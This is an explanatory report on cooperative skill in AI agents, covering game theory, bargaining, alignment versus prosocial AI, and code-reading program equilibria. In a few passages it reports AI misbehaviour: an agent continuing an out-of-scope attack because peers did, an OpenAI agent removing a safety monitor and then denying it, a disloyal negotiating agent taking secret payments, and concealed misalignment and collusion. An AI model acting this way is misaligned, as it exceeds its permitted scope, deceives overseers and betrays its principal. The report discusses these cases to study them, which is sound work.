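# Cooperative skill in advanced AI systems: how it is measured and trained, and whether it grows with capability

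## Cooperation problems and the skills that solve them

In AI research, cooperative skill is an AI system's ability to reach outcomes that leave both it and its partners better off, across a variety of partners and situations. Some researchers call it cooperative capability or cooperative intelligence. The partners may be people or other AI systems. The system usually acts for a person or organisation, such as a shopper or a company, which researchers call its principal.

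Cooperative skill matters only where there is a cooperation problem. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a situation in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal, such as a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. In one of the paper's examples, a driver in busy traffic needs to cross several lanes. A second driver would make room, but only if the first will keep moving and not stay in the lane. Countries would also gain from pooling medical supplies against a pandemic, but in a crisis each government faces heavy pressure to keep its own supplies at home.

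Economists describe what the parties could gain using the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no party can be made better off without making another worse off. At any outcome short of the frontier, some change would help at least one party and hurt none. The frontier does not account for fairness. If two people are sharing a cake, an even split is on the frontier, and so is giving one of them the whole cake.

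### Three small games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It reduces a cooperation problem to a few moves and payoffs, which are numbers measuring how well each outcome serves each player's goals.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

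| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) includes an everyday version. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one. Each would prefer the other's color, and both would rather have two caps than one. Each must choose whether to keep their cap or give it to the other. With the payoffs above, if Rose gives hers away, Bill gets 3 by giving and 5 by keeping. If Rose keeps hers, Bill gets 0 by giving and 1 by keeping. Keeping is better for him either way, and likewise for Rose. So both keep their caps and get 1, although a swap would have given them 3 each.

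Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player could gain by changing alone. It is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto optimal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same thing can happen to people who rationally pursue any goals, not just selfish ones, so two charities with different causes could end up defecting against each other.

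The stag hunt comes from a story in Rousseau. In the version in *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001), a hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other hunter does. Two hunters who go after the stag together get 4 each, and a hunter who tries it alone gets 0. Here cooperating involves no sacrifice, since hunting stag is the best reply to a partner who hunts stag. But hunting hare is also the best reply to a partner who hunts hare, so the game has two equilibria, and only the one where both hunt stag is on the Pareto frontier.

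Doubt about each other keeps the hunters from the stag. A hunter who puts probability *p* on the partner's turning up expects 4*p* from the stag and 3 from the hare, so the stag is worth trying only if *p* is above three quarters. A hunter who thinks the partner equally likely to hunt stag or hare will therefore hunt hare. Cooperation is harder in larger groups. Suppose a hunt with the same payoffs needs all ten members of a party, and each of the other nine has an independent 95 per cent chance of turning up. The chance that all nine turn up is then about 63 per cent, so hare is again the better choice.

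In the last game, players divide a sum that they lose if they fail to agree. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, put it to an informal sample of people. Two players each write down a claim on $100, without talking. If the claims add up to $100 or less, each player gets what they claimed; if they add up to more, neither gets anything. Every pair of claims that adds up to exactly $100 is both on the Pareto frontier and an equilibrium. There are about ten thousand such pairs if claims are made in whole cents, and the players disagree about which is best.

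People nonetheless manage it. In Schelling's sample, 36 out of 40 claimed $50. He called the even split a focal point, a solution prominent enough that each player expects the other to expect it. Small details can move the focal point. When Schelling asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to split a $25 tax bill without talking, 12 out of 16 chose shares of $10 and $15, though the problem has the same logic as the $100 game. When he added family sizes and spending habits to the question, most chose an even split.

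*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) shows that a few plausible conditions single out the bargain with the largest product of the two sides' gains over no agreement. If two parties are splitting $100, get nothing without a deal, and value money in proportion to its amount, that bargain is an equal split, because 50 times 50 is 2,500 while 70 times 30 is 2,100. The derivation assumes that both parties are highly rational, know each other's preferences and are equally good at bargaining. The result is a useful benchmark for outcomes, but it leaves out the differences in skill that a test of AI systems would measure.

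### Common interest and mixed motives

The stag hunt is a common-interest setting because both hunters want the same outcome and need only coordinate. The other two games are mixed-motive settings, in which the players' interests only partly align. Each prisoner would most like to defect while the other cooperates, and each claimant would like the larger share. Dafoe and colleagues define *pure* common interest more strictly, so that whatever raises one player's payoff must also raise the other's. The stag hunt does not meet this definition, because a lone stag hunter who switches to hare goes from 0 to 3 while the partner stays at 3. This report uses the looser sense because the important divide is whether the players want the same outcome.

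Chess belongs to neither class because one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to cooperate about. Dafoe and colleagues argue that such situations are rare. If two players have two options each and only rank the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the vast majority contain some common interest. Research had nonetheless leaned towards pure conflict. By their rough keyword count in 2020, work on conflict games made up 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers.

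### The four components of cooperative skill

Dafoe and colleagues divide what cooperation requires into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Different games call for different ones.

Understanding means taking adequate account of how others will behave, and of the beliefs and preferences behind their behaviour. In the stag hunt, the best choice depends on *p*, so predicting the partner well solves most of the problem. In bargaining, understanding also shows the parties what they could gain. Nash gives the example of Bill and Jack, who have goods to barter but no money. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, while Bill's book is worth 4 to Jack and 2 to Bill. In the solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, and gains 12 units while Jack gains 5. Two traders who did not know each other's tastes could easily miss that exchange.

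More understanding can also reduce cooperation. Suppose two players know they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. Nothing follows the tenth round, so both will defect in it. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Dafoe and colleagues point out that players who reason through fewer steps can keep cooperating. They also cite experiments in which people contributed more to a common pot when they had to decide quickly.

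Communication is enough to solve the stag hunt. If one hunter says "stag" and the other believes it, the other's best reply is to hunt stag, which makes stag the speaker's best choice too. The speaker has no reason to lie, since a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does. Talk alone does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who promises to cooperate still does better by defecting, and does best against a partner who believed the promise. The division game falls in between, because talking lets the players settle on a split, but each has a motive to understate how much he would concede.

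Commitment is the ability to make promises or threats that others have reason to believe. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate has to be conditional to secure cooperation in return. If A is bound to cooperate unconditionally, B defects and collects 5. If A is bound to cooperate if and only if B does, B must choose between 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and so cooperates. People make such promises credible by signing contracts or staking their reputations. Conditional commitments are usually harder to construct than unconditional ones because they bind somebody to a more complicated pattern of behaviour.

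In the division game, a player who could irrevocably commit to claiming $70 before the other wrote anything would leave the other to choose between $30 and nothing. But if both players commit to $70, neither gets anything. Schelling describes a similar use of commitment by one of two people trying to find each other. One announces his position and says that his radio can send but not receive, so the other has to do all the walking.

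Institutions are the conventions, norms and formal rules that shape the game itself. A fine is the plainest case. Take anything more than 2 points from a defector in the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. Repetition works less directly. Skyrms considers a game that has a 60 per cent chance of continuing after each round, and two ways of playing it: always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. With the payoffs in the table above, his argument gives these expected totals for the player choosing the row:

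| | Partner cooperates until crossed | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until crossed | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Always defect | 6.5 | 2.5 |

Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so each player now does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and defecting if the other defects. This is an easier problem, but cooperating still takes trust.

An institution can help without any power to punish. In another of Schelling's problems, the owner and the finder of $16 had to write down compatible claims or lose the money. A respected mediator suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, then left. All 15 people who answered followed the suggestion.

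The fourth component differs somewhat from the others because it is only partly a skill. An agent can be good at proposing or using rules, but a fine that makes everybody cooperate is part of the setting, as are some aids to commitment, such as tamper-proof hardware. Two agents can therefore reach the Pareto frontier because they are skilful or because somebody designed the game well.

### Agents and training by reward

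Most AI systems at issue today are language-model agents. Developers train a language model on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The model becomes an agent when software connects it to tools and runs it in a loop. At each step, the model reads a description of the situation and writes a message or a command. The software carries this out and returns the result as text for the model to read at the next step. This lets the model send an email, run a program or make an offer to another agent.

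In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to higher scores. What it learns therefore depends heavily on what the score counts. If developers reward each of two learners only for its own payoff in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so training will push both towards defecting, which earns them 1 point each.

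In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2024) expect game theory to supply the tools for analysing interactions between advanced AI systems, but warn that AI agents differ in some ways from the agents it has traditionally studied. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that machines may exchange far more information with each other than people can, and may follow the principles of rational choice more closely. Machines may also cooperate well only with familiar kinds of partners. Self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles struggled with assertive human drivers, who would, for instance, inch forward at intersections.

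### What is in dispute

Whether anyone can measure cooperative skill is an open question, even in games this small. An agent needs no skill to score 3 in the prisoner's dilemma if its partner cooperates with everybody, and 1 is the best possible score against a partner who always defects. A score also doesn't separate what an agent can do from what it tends to do. *What is Cooperative AI?*, an introductory course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses this distinction between capabilities and dispositions at the start.

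Researchers also disagree about whether cooperative skill will grow by itself as models become more capable. Better reasoning would help Bill and Jack find their trade, but it would also help two players work out that they should defect from the first round onward. If the skill does not grow by itself, developers would have to train it. It is uncertain how well they can, because the partners an agent meets in training may be nothing like the ones it meets later. It is also not obvious that they should, because cooperation can harm people outside the agreement. For example, two rival sellers who keep their prices high have solved a prisoner's dilemma, but their customers pay more as a result.

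## How cooperative skill differs from alignment and from prosocial AI

Someone who calls an AI system "cooperative" may mean that it does what its user wants, that it is kind to everyone, or that it is good at reaching agreements. Researchers pursue these as separate aims, and a system can succeed at any one while failing at the others.

Alignment research tries to make a system do what its principal intends. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives a broader common definition, which is acting according to human intentions or values. Großmann objects that this is too loose to serve as a target, because people's values conflict and change, and AI systems may change them. The objection is weaker for an agent doing one task for one person, who can at least explain what she wants.

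Work on prosocial AI tries to make a system give weight to the welfare of others, not only that of the person it serves. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), for instance, suggests agents that help strangers, return help and take an intrinsic interest in others achieving their goals. Confusingly, it lists this under "cooperative AI".

Work on cooperative skill takes a system's goals as given. Dafoe and colleagues ask how parties can better satisfy the preferences they each already have. They describe alignment as a "vertical" problem, because the human's wishes take priority over the machine's, and cooperation as a mainly "horizontal" one, because it involves several principals whose preferences all count.

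### A sale negotiated by two agents

Suppose Ana is selling a van, Ben wants to buy it, and each has an AI agent to negotiate. Ana needs the van for a job until the end of the month, so she would want at least $9,500 to hand it over today, but only $8,000 to hand it over at the end of the month. Ben would pay up to $9,000 today or $8,800 at the end of the month. No price today would suit both of them, but if they wait until the end of the month, they have a gain of $800 to share.

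The table shows how Ana might fare with four different agents, if Ben's agent is loyal to him and opens with a low offer.

| Ana's agent | Outcome | Ana's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful but unskilled | No sale | $0 | $0 |
| Skilled but generous | $7,600, later handover | −$400 | $1,200 |
| Skilled and faithful | $8,400, later handover | $400 | $400 |
| Skilled but disloyal | $8,100, later handover, and $200 from Ben to the agent | $100 | $500 |

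The unskilled agent assumes that the handover will be today and holds out for $9,500. It is right to turn down $9,000 for a handover today, and it tries throughout to do what Ana wants, but it never finds the deal.

The generous agent values a dollar for Ben as much as a dollar for Ana. The two gains add up to $800 whatever the price, so it has no reason to prefer one price over another. It accepts Ben's opening offer, which leaves Ana worse off than if she had kept the van.

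The skilled and faithful agent asks when Ben needs the van, proposes the later date and settles at $8,400, the price given by Nash's solution. A tougher agent might have got Ana more. Cooperative skill determines whether the parties find the $800 and reach an agreement, but an agent's goals determine how hard it presses for a larger share.

Cooperative skill is useful to an agent whatever its goals. A disloyal agent, for example, can be as good as a loyal one at finding a deal, but use its position to take a secret payment.

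### Skill and disposition

Allan Dafoe distinguished cooperative skill from niceness in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Dafoe helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation and was by then directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that the language models he used already seemed nice and cooperative. Dafoe agreed that they were nice, but said that they mostly dealt with one user at a time and rarely had to solve a cooperation problem, so nobody knew how skilled they were. Google's current model was then Gemini 1.5, so his remark doesn't show how skilled today's systems are.

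The Cooperative AI Foundation also calls dispositions "propensities". Its *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* gives spite, vengefulness and attachment to a particular idea of fairness as examples. Some can help or hurt, depending on the context. A readiness to punish makes cooperation worthwhile in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But if two players each cooperate until the other defects and then never cooperate again, one player mistaking a cooperative move for a defection will lead both to defect for the rest of the game.

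The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* warns that many such capabilities are dual-use, and favours research that distinguishes desirable uses from undesirable ones.

If Ana's agent comes back without a sale, she cannot tell whether it overlooked the later date or found it and held out for too much money. Experiments, however, can distinguish inability to cooperate from unwillingness.

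### Whether alignment is enough

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe argued that alignment is not enough for good outcomes. Even if great powers had AI systems that did exactly what each power intended, their interests would still conflict, and they could still fight wars, gamble over nuclear weapons or fail to prepare for pandemics. Similarly, two perfectly aligned agents in a prisoner's dilemma would defect just as their owners would.

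*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the more general claim that capable and aligned agents may produce arbitrarily disastrous outcomes even when their objectives are arbitrarily similar. In the stag hunt, a mild case, two hunters who agree that the stag is best can still both settle for hare. The Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) points to traffic jams, bank runs and depleted fisheries, which people produce even when they act in good faith.

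Dafoe's practical example is the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading set off a sudden sell-off in the American stock market. Each program followed a rule that made sense in normal conditions, but the programs reacted to one another and the selling got out of control until emergency safeguards halted trading. Dafoe put the paper losses in the trillions of dollars, though the usual figure is about one trillion.

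He also mentioned online booksellers whose pricing programs drove a book's price into the millions. This could happen if one program always charged 1 per cent less than its rival, and the rival always charged 25 per cent more than the first. Each round would multiply the price by about 1.24, so a $50 book would pass $1 million after 47 rounds. Both programs would be following their sellers' instructions, but neither seller would sell the book.

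The trading and bookselling cases are only weak support for Dafoe's argument, because they were partly failures of alignment. The programs followed their instructions, but their owners didn't intend to sell good shares at absurd prices or list a paperback for a million dollars. A system that understood those intentions would have stopped. The prisoner's dilemma is better support, because each agent understands its owner perfectly and both owners still do worse than if the agents had cooperated.

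Dafoe's stronger claim is that good outcomes do not strictly require solving alignment. He imagines that developers have solved 90 per cent of the problem. Their models behave as intended within certain bounds, and the developers know they could not trust models scaled too far. With global coordination, humanity could deploy AI only where it was safe.

This works only if developers know where the bounds are. Dafoe noted that a misaligned system might hide its misalignment, in which case they would not. The coordination in his example is also between people and governments, so it supports building cooperatively skilled AI only if such AI would help them coordinate. He thinks it could, and one of his examples is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a language model that drafts statements of common ground for people who disagree about a policy. According to Dafoe, its developers reported that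 it wrote better statements than the people they employed to do the same job.

Researchers who would put alignment first can reply that an aligned and highly capable system would solve cooperation problems whenever its owner asked it to. Dafoe attributes to Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman the related view that cooperation between advanced AI systems is very important but will come as a by-product of general ability. The van sale supports these views, because a capable agent told only to do well by Ana would have good reason to ask about dates. In the one-off prisoner's dilemma, however, defecting is still best for an aligned agent's owner, however capable the agent is, unless both agents can bind themselves to cooperate. Two capable agents might invent a way to do so, but one cannot do it alone. How much cooperation alignment and capability would produce therefore depends on how many real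 problems are like the van sale rather than the prisoner's dilemma.

The other part of the reply is that an unaligned system would use its cooperative skill against people, much as the disloyal agent did against Ana. Dafoe reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have argued for AI that might be superhuman at materials science but socially simple, and so easier for people to manage. Dafoe concedes that collusion among AI systems is probably one of the biggest drawbacks of his programme.

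Misaligned agents already influence one another. Großmann cites an investigation by the AI evaluator METR into a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI model host Hugging Face. One agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, but carried on because the task was otherwise impossible and its peers were doing the same. This looks more like following a crowd than skilled cooperation, but greater cooperative skill would hardly have made the agent's behavior safer.

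The reply is a good reason to secure alignment before adding much cooperative skill, because a skilled but disloyal agent can cheat Ana without her ever finding out, while a faithful but unskilled one loses her a sale. But the reply does not show that alignment would be enough once developers achieved it.

### Training agents to care about others

The simplest way to build concern for others into an agent trained by reward is to add its partner's payoff, multiplied by a weight *w*, to its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing a cooperator then gets 3 + 3*w* for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so cooperating is better if *w* is above two thirds. Against a defector, it gets 5*w* for cooperating and 1 + *w* for defecting, so cooperating is better if *w* is above one quarter. Oddly, an agent with a weight of one half would therefore cooperate with defectors but defect against cooperators.

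Inequity aversion avoids that problem. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed this formula for how people value an outcome shared with one other person:

value = own payoff − α × (other's lead) − β × (own lead)

A player's lead is the amount by which its payoff exceeds the other player's, or zero if it is behind. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator puts the agent 5 points ahead and is worth 5 − 5β. Mutual cooperation is still worth 3, so the agent cooperates with a cooperator if β is above 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −5α and defecting is worth 1, so the agent defects. With β above 0.4, the game is therefore a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice.

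Inequity aversion also makes an agent harder to exploit in bargaining. If α is one half, Ana's agent will refuse any price below $8,200. At $8,100, Ana gains $100 and Ben gains $700, so her agent values the deal at 100 − 300 = −200. Refusing protects Ana if Ben's agent realises it has to offer more, but otherwise she loses a sale that would have made her $100.

Social value orientation comes from psychology, where researchers ask people to choose between ways of dividing money with somebody else and express the result as an angle, θ. Developers can use the same angle to set an agent's reward:

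reward = cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × partner's payoff

At 0° the agent is selfish, at 45° it weighs both payoffs equally, and at 90° it counts only its partner's. At a negative angle, it gains from its partner's losses. The angle is another way to express the weighted reward. Above about 34°, cooperating with a cooperator becomes the better choice. Researchers can use the angle to place people and machines on one scale and to train agents in groups with a mix of orientations.

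All these formulas need a number for the partner's payoff. The designer of a simulated game knows that number, but Ana's agent does not know what the van is worth to Ben and has to ask, observe or guess. An agent therefore needs some cooperative skill to act on its concern for others.

### Whether anyone would use a generous agent

Even if this training works, Dafoe expects competition to favour other kinds of agent. In the 80,000 Hours interview he said he would want his AI in a negotiation to be "a faithful delegate to the interests of the principal" rather than nice. Ana is $800 better off with the skilled and faithful agent than with the generous one. Ben has the same reason to avoid a generous agent, although each would like the other to have one. The Cooperative AI Foundation agrees that people would be unlikely to deploy an altruistic agent that others can exploit.

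It therefore looks for propensities that lead to mutual benefit even when "exploiter agents" are present. Inequity aversion is one such propensity in the prisoner's dilemma, provided the agent can tell a cooperator from a defector.

Repeated dealings make this easier. In the repeated game described earlier, an agent that cooperates until its partner defects scores 1 point more than a constant defector would when its partner uses the same strategy, and 1 point less when its partner always defects. Even a selfish owner would choose such an agent if more than half of its partners used the same strategy.

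This is a good answer to Dafoe when agents meet repeatedly or can check each other's records. It helps little in a one-off sale between strangers or in a population where most agents defect. The Foundation is also seeking research on whether cooperative propensities would survive further optimisation, so even a well-chosen propensity might not last.

Owners' choices are also limited. Many agents run on models from a few companies, which decide how ruthless a user can make an agent.

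### Where the aims overlap

Assistance games treat alignment as a cooperation problem. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a machine share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to learn it from what the person does.

Suppose Ana's agent has an offer of $8,400. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that she wants to sell now, which would make accepting worth $400 to her, and a 40 per cent chance that she would rather wait for a better buyer, in which case accepting would cost her $300. Accepting at once is worth 0.6 × 400 − 0.4 × 300 = $120 on average, and refusing is worth nothing. If the agent asks first, it will accept only when Ana wants to sell, which is worth 0.6 × 400 = $240 on average. Asking adds $120, so the agent should ask unless answering would take more than $120 worth of Ana's time and trouble. Ana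 also has good reason to make her wishes clear, because the agent will act on them.

The agent here uses understanding and communication, both components of cooperative skill, to become better aligned with Ana. It doesn't have to care about Ben to do this. Dafoe and colleagues call an aligned person and machine an edge case of cooperation, because their interests are identical.

Großmann points out that behaviour is incomplete evidence of what someone intends or values. Serving several people is harder than serving one, because their goals may conflict and there may be no single reward to learn. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) compares this with being a trustee, whom the law can require to deal impartially with several beneficiaries.

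OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, combines alignment with some concern for others. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the other four are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, and minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. An agent that lived up to these values would presumably not hide faulty brakes from Ben to get Ana a better price.

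But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. It reasons that if OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

The October revision seems to have moved slightly further from prosocial AI. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises OpenAI for no longer giving love of humanity its own section. He also notes that users can now override the principle on controlling side effects, though he considers the old and new versions similar overall.

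The Spec is evidence of what OpenAI is aiming for, but the company's models do not fully live up to it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted this a week after disclosing that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

None of the five values is about being good at finding deals. If Ana's agent ran on an OpenAI model, the Spec would apply to its loyalty to her and its treatment of Ben, but whether it thought to ask about the end of the month would depend on the model's abilities.

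## The case that cooperative skill will grow with general capability

A more capable agent should find more deals like the later handover of Ana's van, and many people expect capability to improve cooperation as a whole. They think developers who build generally capable AI will get cooperative skill without aiming for it.

Rob Wiblin put this argument to Dafoe in the 80,000 Hours interview. Other parties can help or hinder almost any goal, so an agent has reason to learn to cooperate whatever it is trying to do. An agent that could not cooperate would be bad at its job, which gives developers a commercial reason to supply the skill. Thoughtful people can work out how to avoid pointless conflict, and an equally insightful model presumably could too. Dafoe accepted much of this, and he expects almost any programme of AI development to produce some cooperative skill as a by-product.

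Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with at least broadly human abilities. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an AGI might rewrite its own goals to become better at cooperating, bargaining and making promises. For this to work, others would need to observe those goals, at least in part. The same drive would also make the AGI better at threats and blackmail.

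The commercial part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because if Ana cannot tell a missed deal from an impossible one, she cannot choose the agent that misses fewer. A company that runs thousands of negotiations could compare agents' average results, so the market should reward cooperative skill among such companies first.

### Why rational parties fight

An agent may have good reason to cooperate and still be unable to. The optimistic case therefore needs an explanation of what stops rational parties from cooperating, and most writers on AI conflict take theirs from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two states fight when both would be better off agreeing to the same final settlement without fighting.

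In his example, two parties must divide $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Both prefer any split that gives each more than $30, so either party's share can be anything between $30 and $70.

More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the damage fighting does to A and B. Both sides prefer peace if A's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. A stronger army shifts this range but does not eliminate it. The range exists whenever fighting does damage, the prize can be divided and neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake.

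Fearon found three ways rational parties could still end up fighting. One is private information that a party has reason to misrepresent. If both sides in the example are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy both. Rational parties with the same information would agree on the odds, so at least one must know something the other does not.

Uncertainty about the cost of war can be enough to cause one. Suppose A makes one final offer. A knows that each side is equally likely to win a war, but not what war would cost B. A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the cost is $20, in which case B will accept $30, and a 20 per cent chance that it is only $5, in which case B will accept no less than $45. Offering $45 guarantees peace and leaves A with $55. Offering $30 leaves A with $70 if B accepts and an expected $30 if B fights, for an average of 0.8 ×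 70 + 0.2 × 30 = $62. A therefore makes the low offer and takes a one-in-five chance of war. B cannot prevent this by announcing that war would cost it little, because it would say the same if war would cost it a lot.

Parties may also be unable to commit to a peaceful settlement. Suppose the $100 will not be divided until next year, when A's chance of winning a war will have fallen from 50 to 20 per cent. War would then be worth nothing to A and $60 to B. Splitting the remaining $40 evenly would give A only $20, whereas fighting now is worth $30 to A. B would promise A $35 to keep the peace, but next year B will have no reason to pay that much, so A attacks now.

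The last cause is a prize that the parties cannot divide, such as a throne or a holy site. Fearon found this cause the least convincing, because the parties can usually add a payment or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, describes a lottery from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries that trust the same war simulator could run it once and give a disputed territory to the simulated winner. Each would have the same chance of winning as in a real war, without the destruction. But the loser might fight anyway, so a lottery works only if both sides can commit to accepting the result.

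That leaves information and commitment as the main obstacles. Machines might overcome both. According to *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, computer systems could be much better than people at letting others see how they work and at making sophisticated conditional commitments.

### What AI agents could do that people cannot

The simplest advantage, which Wiblin pointed out, is that AI systems can hold far longer conversations than people would think worthwhile. Longer conversations would help two agents find a complicated trade, like Nash's exchange of seven goods between Bill and Jack. They would help less when a party claims its war costs are low and nobody believes it, since making the claim at greater length doesn't make it more credible.

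Wiblin also suggested letting the other side test a copy of an agent. If the copy kept its bargains in thousands of trials, the other side would have good evidence that the original would too. People can offer only their past record, which rarely covers the exact situation at hand.

Negotiators often hold back information because the other side could use it against them. Dafoe described how two AI delegates could avoid this problem by bargaining in a sealed environment that released only an agreed deal or the news that there was none. One side's delegate could reveal a secret weapon there without the other side's generals learning how it worked. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton describes parties sending copies of themselves, which inspect each other and report back only what the parties need to reach a bargain. The inspection is important because sealing the environment would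 not reveal whether a delegate was lying.

A more ambitious device, which Dafoe credits to Carl Shulman, might solve commitment problems. Two AI systems would jointly build a third, each checking that it had no hidden bias towards the other, and then give it the power to decide. Clifton describes a similar "value handshake", in which the parties build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. In the example of the shifting balance of power, A would no longer have to trust B to pay the $35, because B would no longer control the decision. This goes well beyond the mediators people have already tried. Dafoe finds it the most compelling account of how AI could solve commitment problems, but does not think anyone should count on it.

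### Programs that read each other's code

*Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the most precise version of the optimistic case. In its model, players submit computer programs to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. In the one-off prisoner's dilemma, both players might submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

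With the payoffs used earlier, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by changing programs. The players have secured cooperation without repeated play, a court or any concern for each other.

The solution is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy, which changes nothing about how it runs, would make the two programs defect against each other. Researchers have found programs that cooperate despite such differences. Some, such as those in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), search for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate, and defect if they do not find one. A result in logic called Löb's theorem lets two such programs both find the proof, even though each one's choice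 depends on the other's. These programs never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

Other programs run the opponent's program to see what it does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that such programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave identically. Two programs that always simulated each other would never finish. But if each cooperates unconditionally 5 per cent of the time and otherwise copies what its simulated opponent does, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, always in cooperation. A program that always defects would average 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 against such an opponent, far less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

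All this assumes that a program's code reveals what its owner will do. Clifton's 2020 agenda gives the example of two robots, A and B, that must each press a button. Even if A has proved that B's program outputs "cooperate", B might still press the other button. Today's language models pose a harder problem, because nobody knows how to prove what a model will do from the billions of numerical settings its behaviour depends on. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. Companies would also have commercial reasons to refuse.

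Reading code also gives the players a new choice, because it makes many equilibria possible. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that mutual defection is still an equilibrium, alongside cooperation. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) describes Tennenholtz's general result that programs can sustain any pair of strategies that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, B could always cooperate while A defects half the time, so that A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. Both prefer this to mutual defection, but B would rather swap roles. The programs can enforce a bargain, but the players still have to agree on which one.

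### The super-cooperative AGI hypothesis

The most optimistic version of this case is what Dafoe calls the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", in which cooperative competence scales with AI until AGIs cooperate well enough to solve the world's coordination problems. If the hypothesis is true, people can concentrate on making AGI safe and aligned, and leave it to solve problems such as arms races and climate change. If it is false, the same plan could produce aligned AGIs that fight one another on behalf of their owners.

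Dafoe thinks most people start out expecting AI to be better than humans at cooperating, but he does not simply endorse the hypothesis. In the interview, he gave reasons why AI systems might fall short of it, or even cooperate less well than people. He also wants researchers to work out what the hypothesis requires and test whether AI is on track to meet it.

The hypothesis makes a much stronger claim than Wiblin's argument from usefulness. Cooperative skill could rise steadily with capability and still leave wars unprevented.

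### A loss that intelligence does not remove

The clearest limit comes from a theorem about buying and selling in Myerson and Satterthwaite's *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). A seller has one object, and there is one possible buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not to the other. The ranges of possible values overlap, either party can walk away, and nobody subsidises the sale. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

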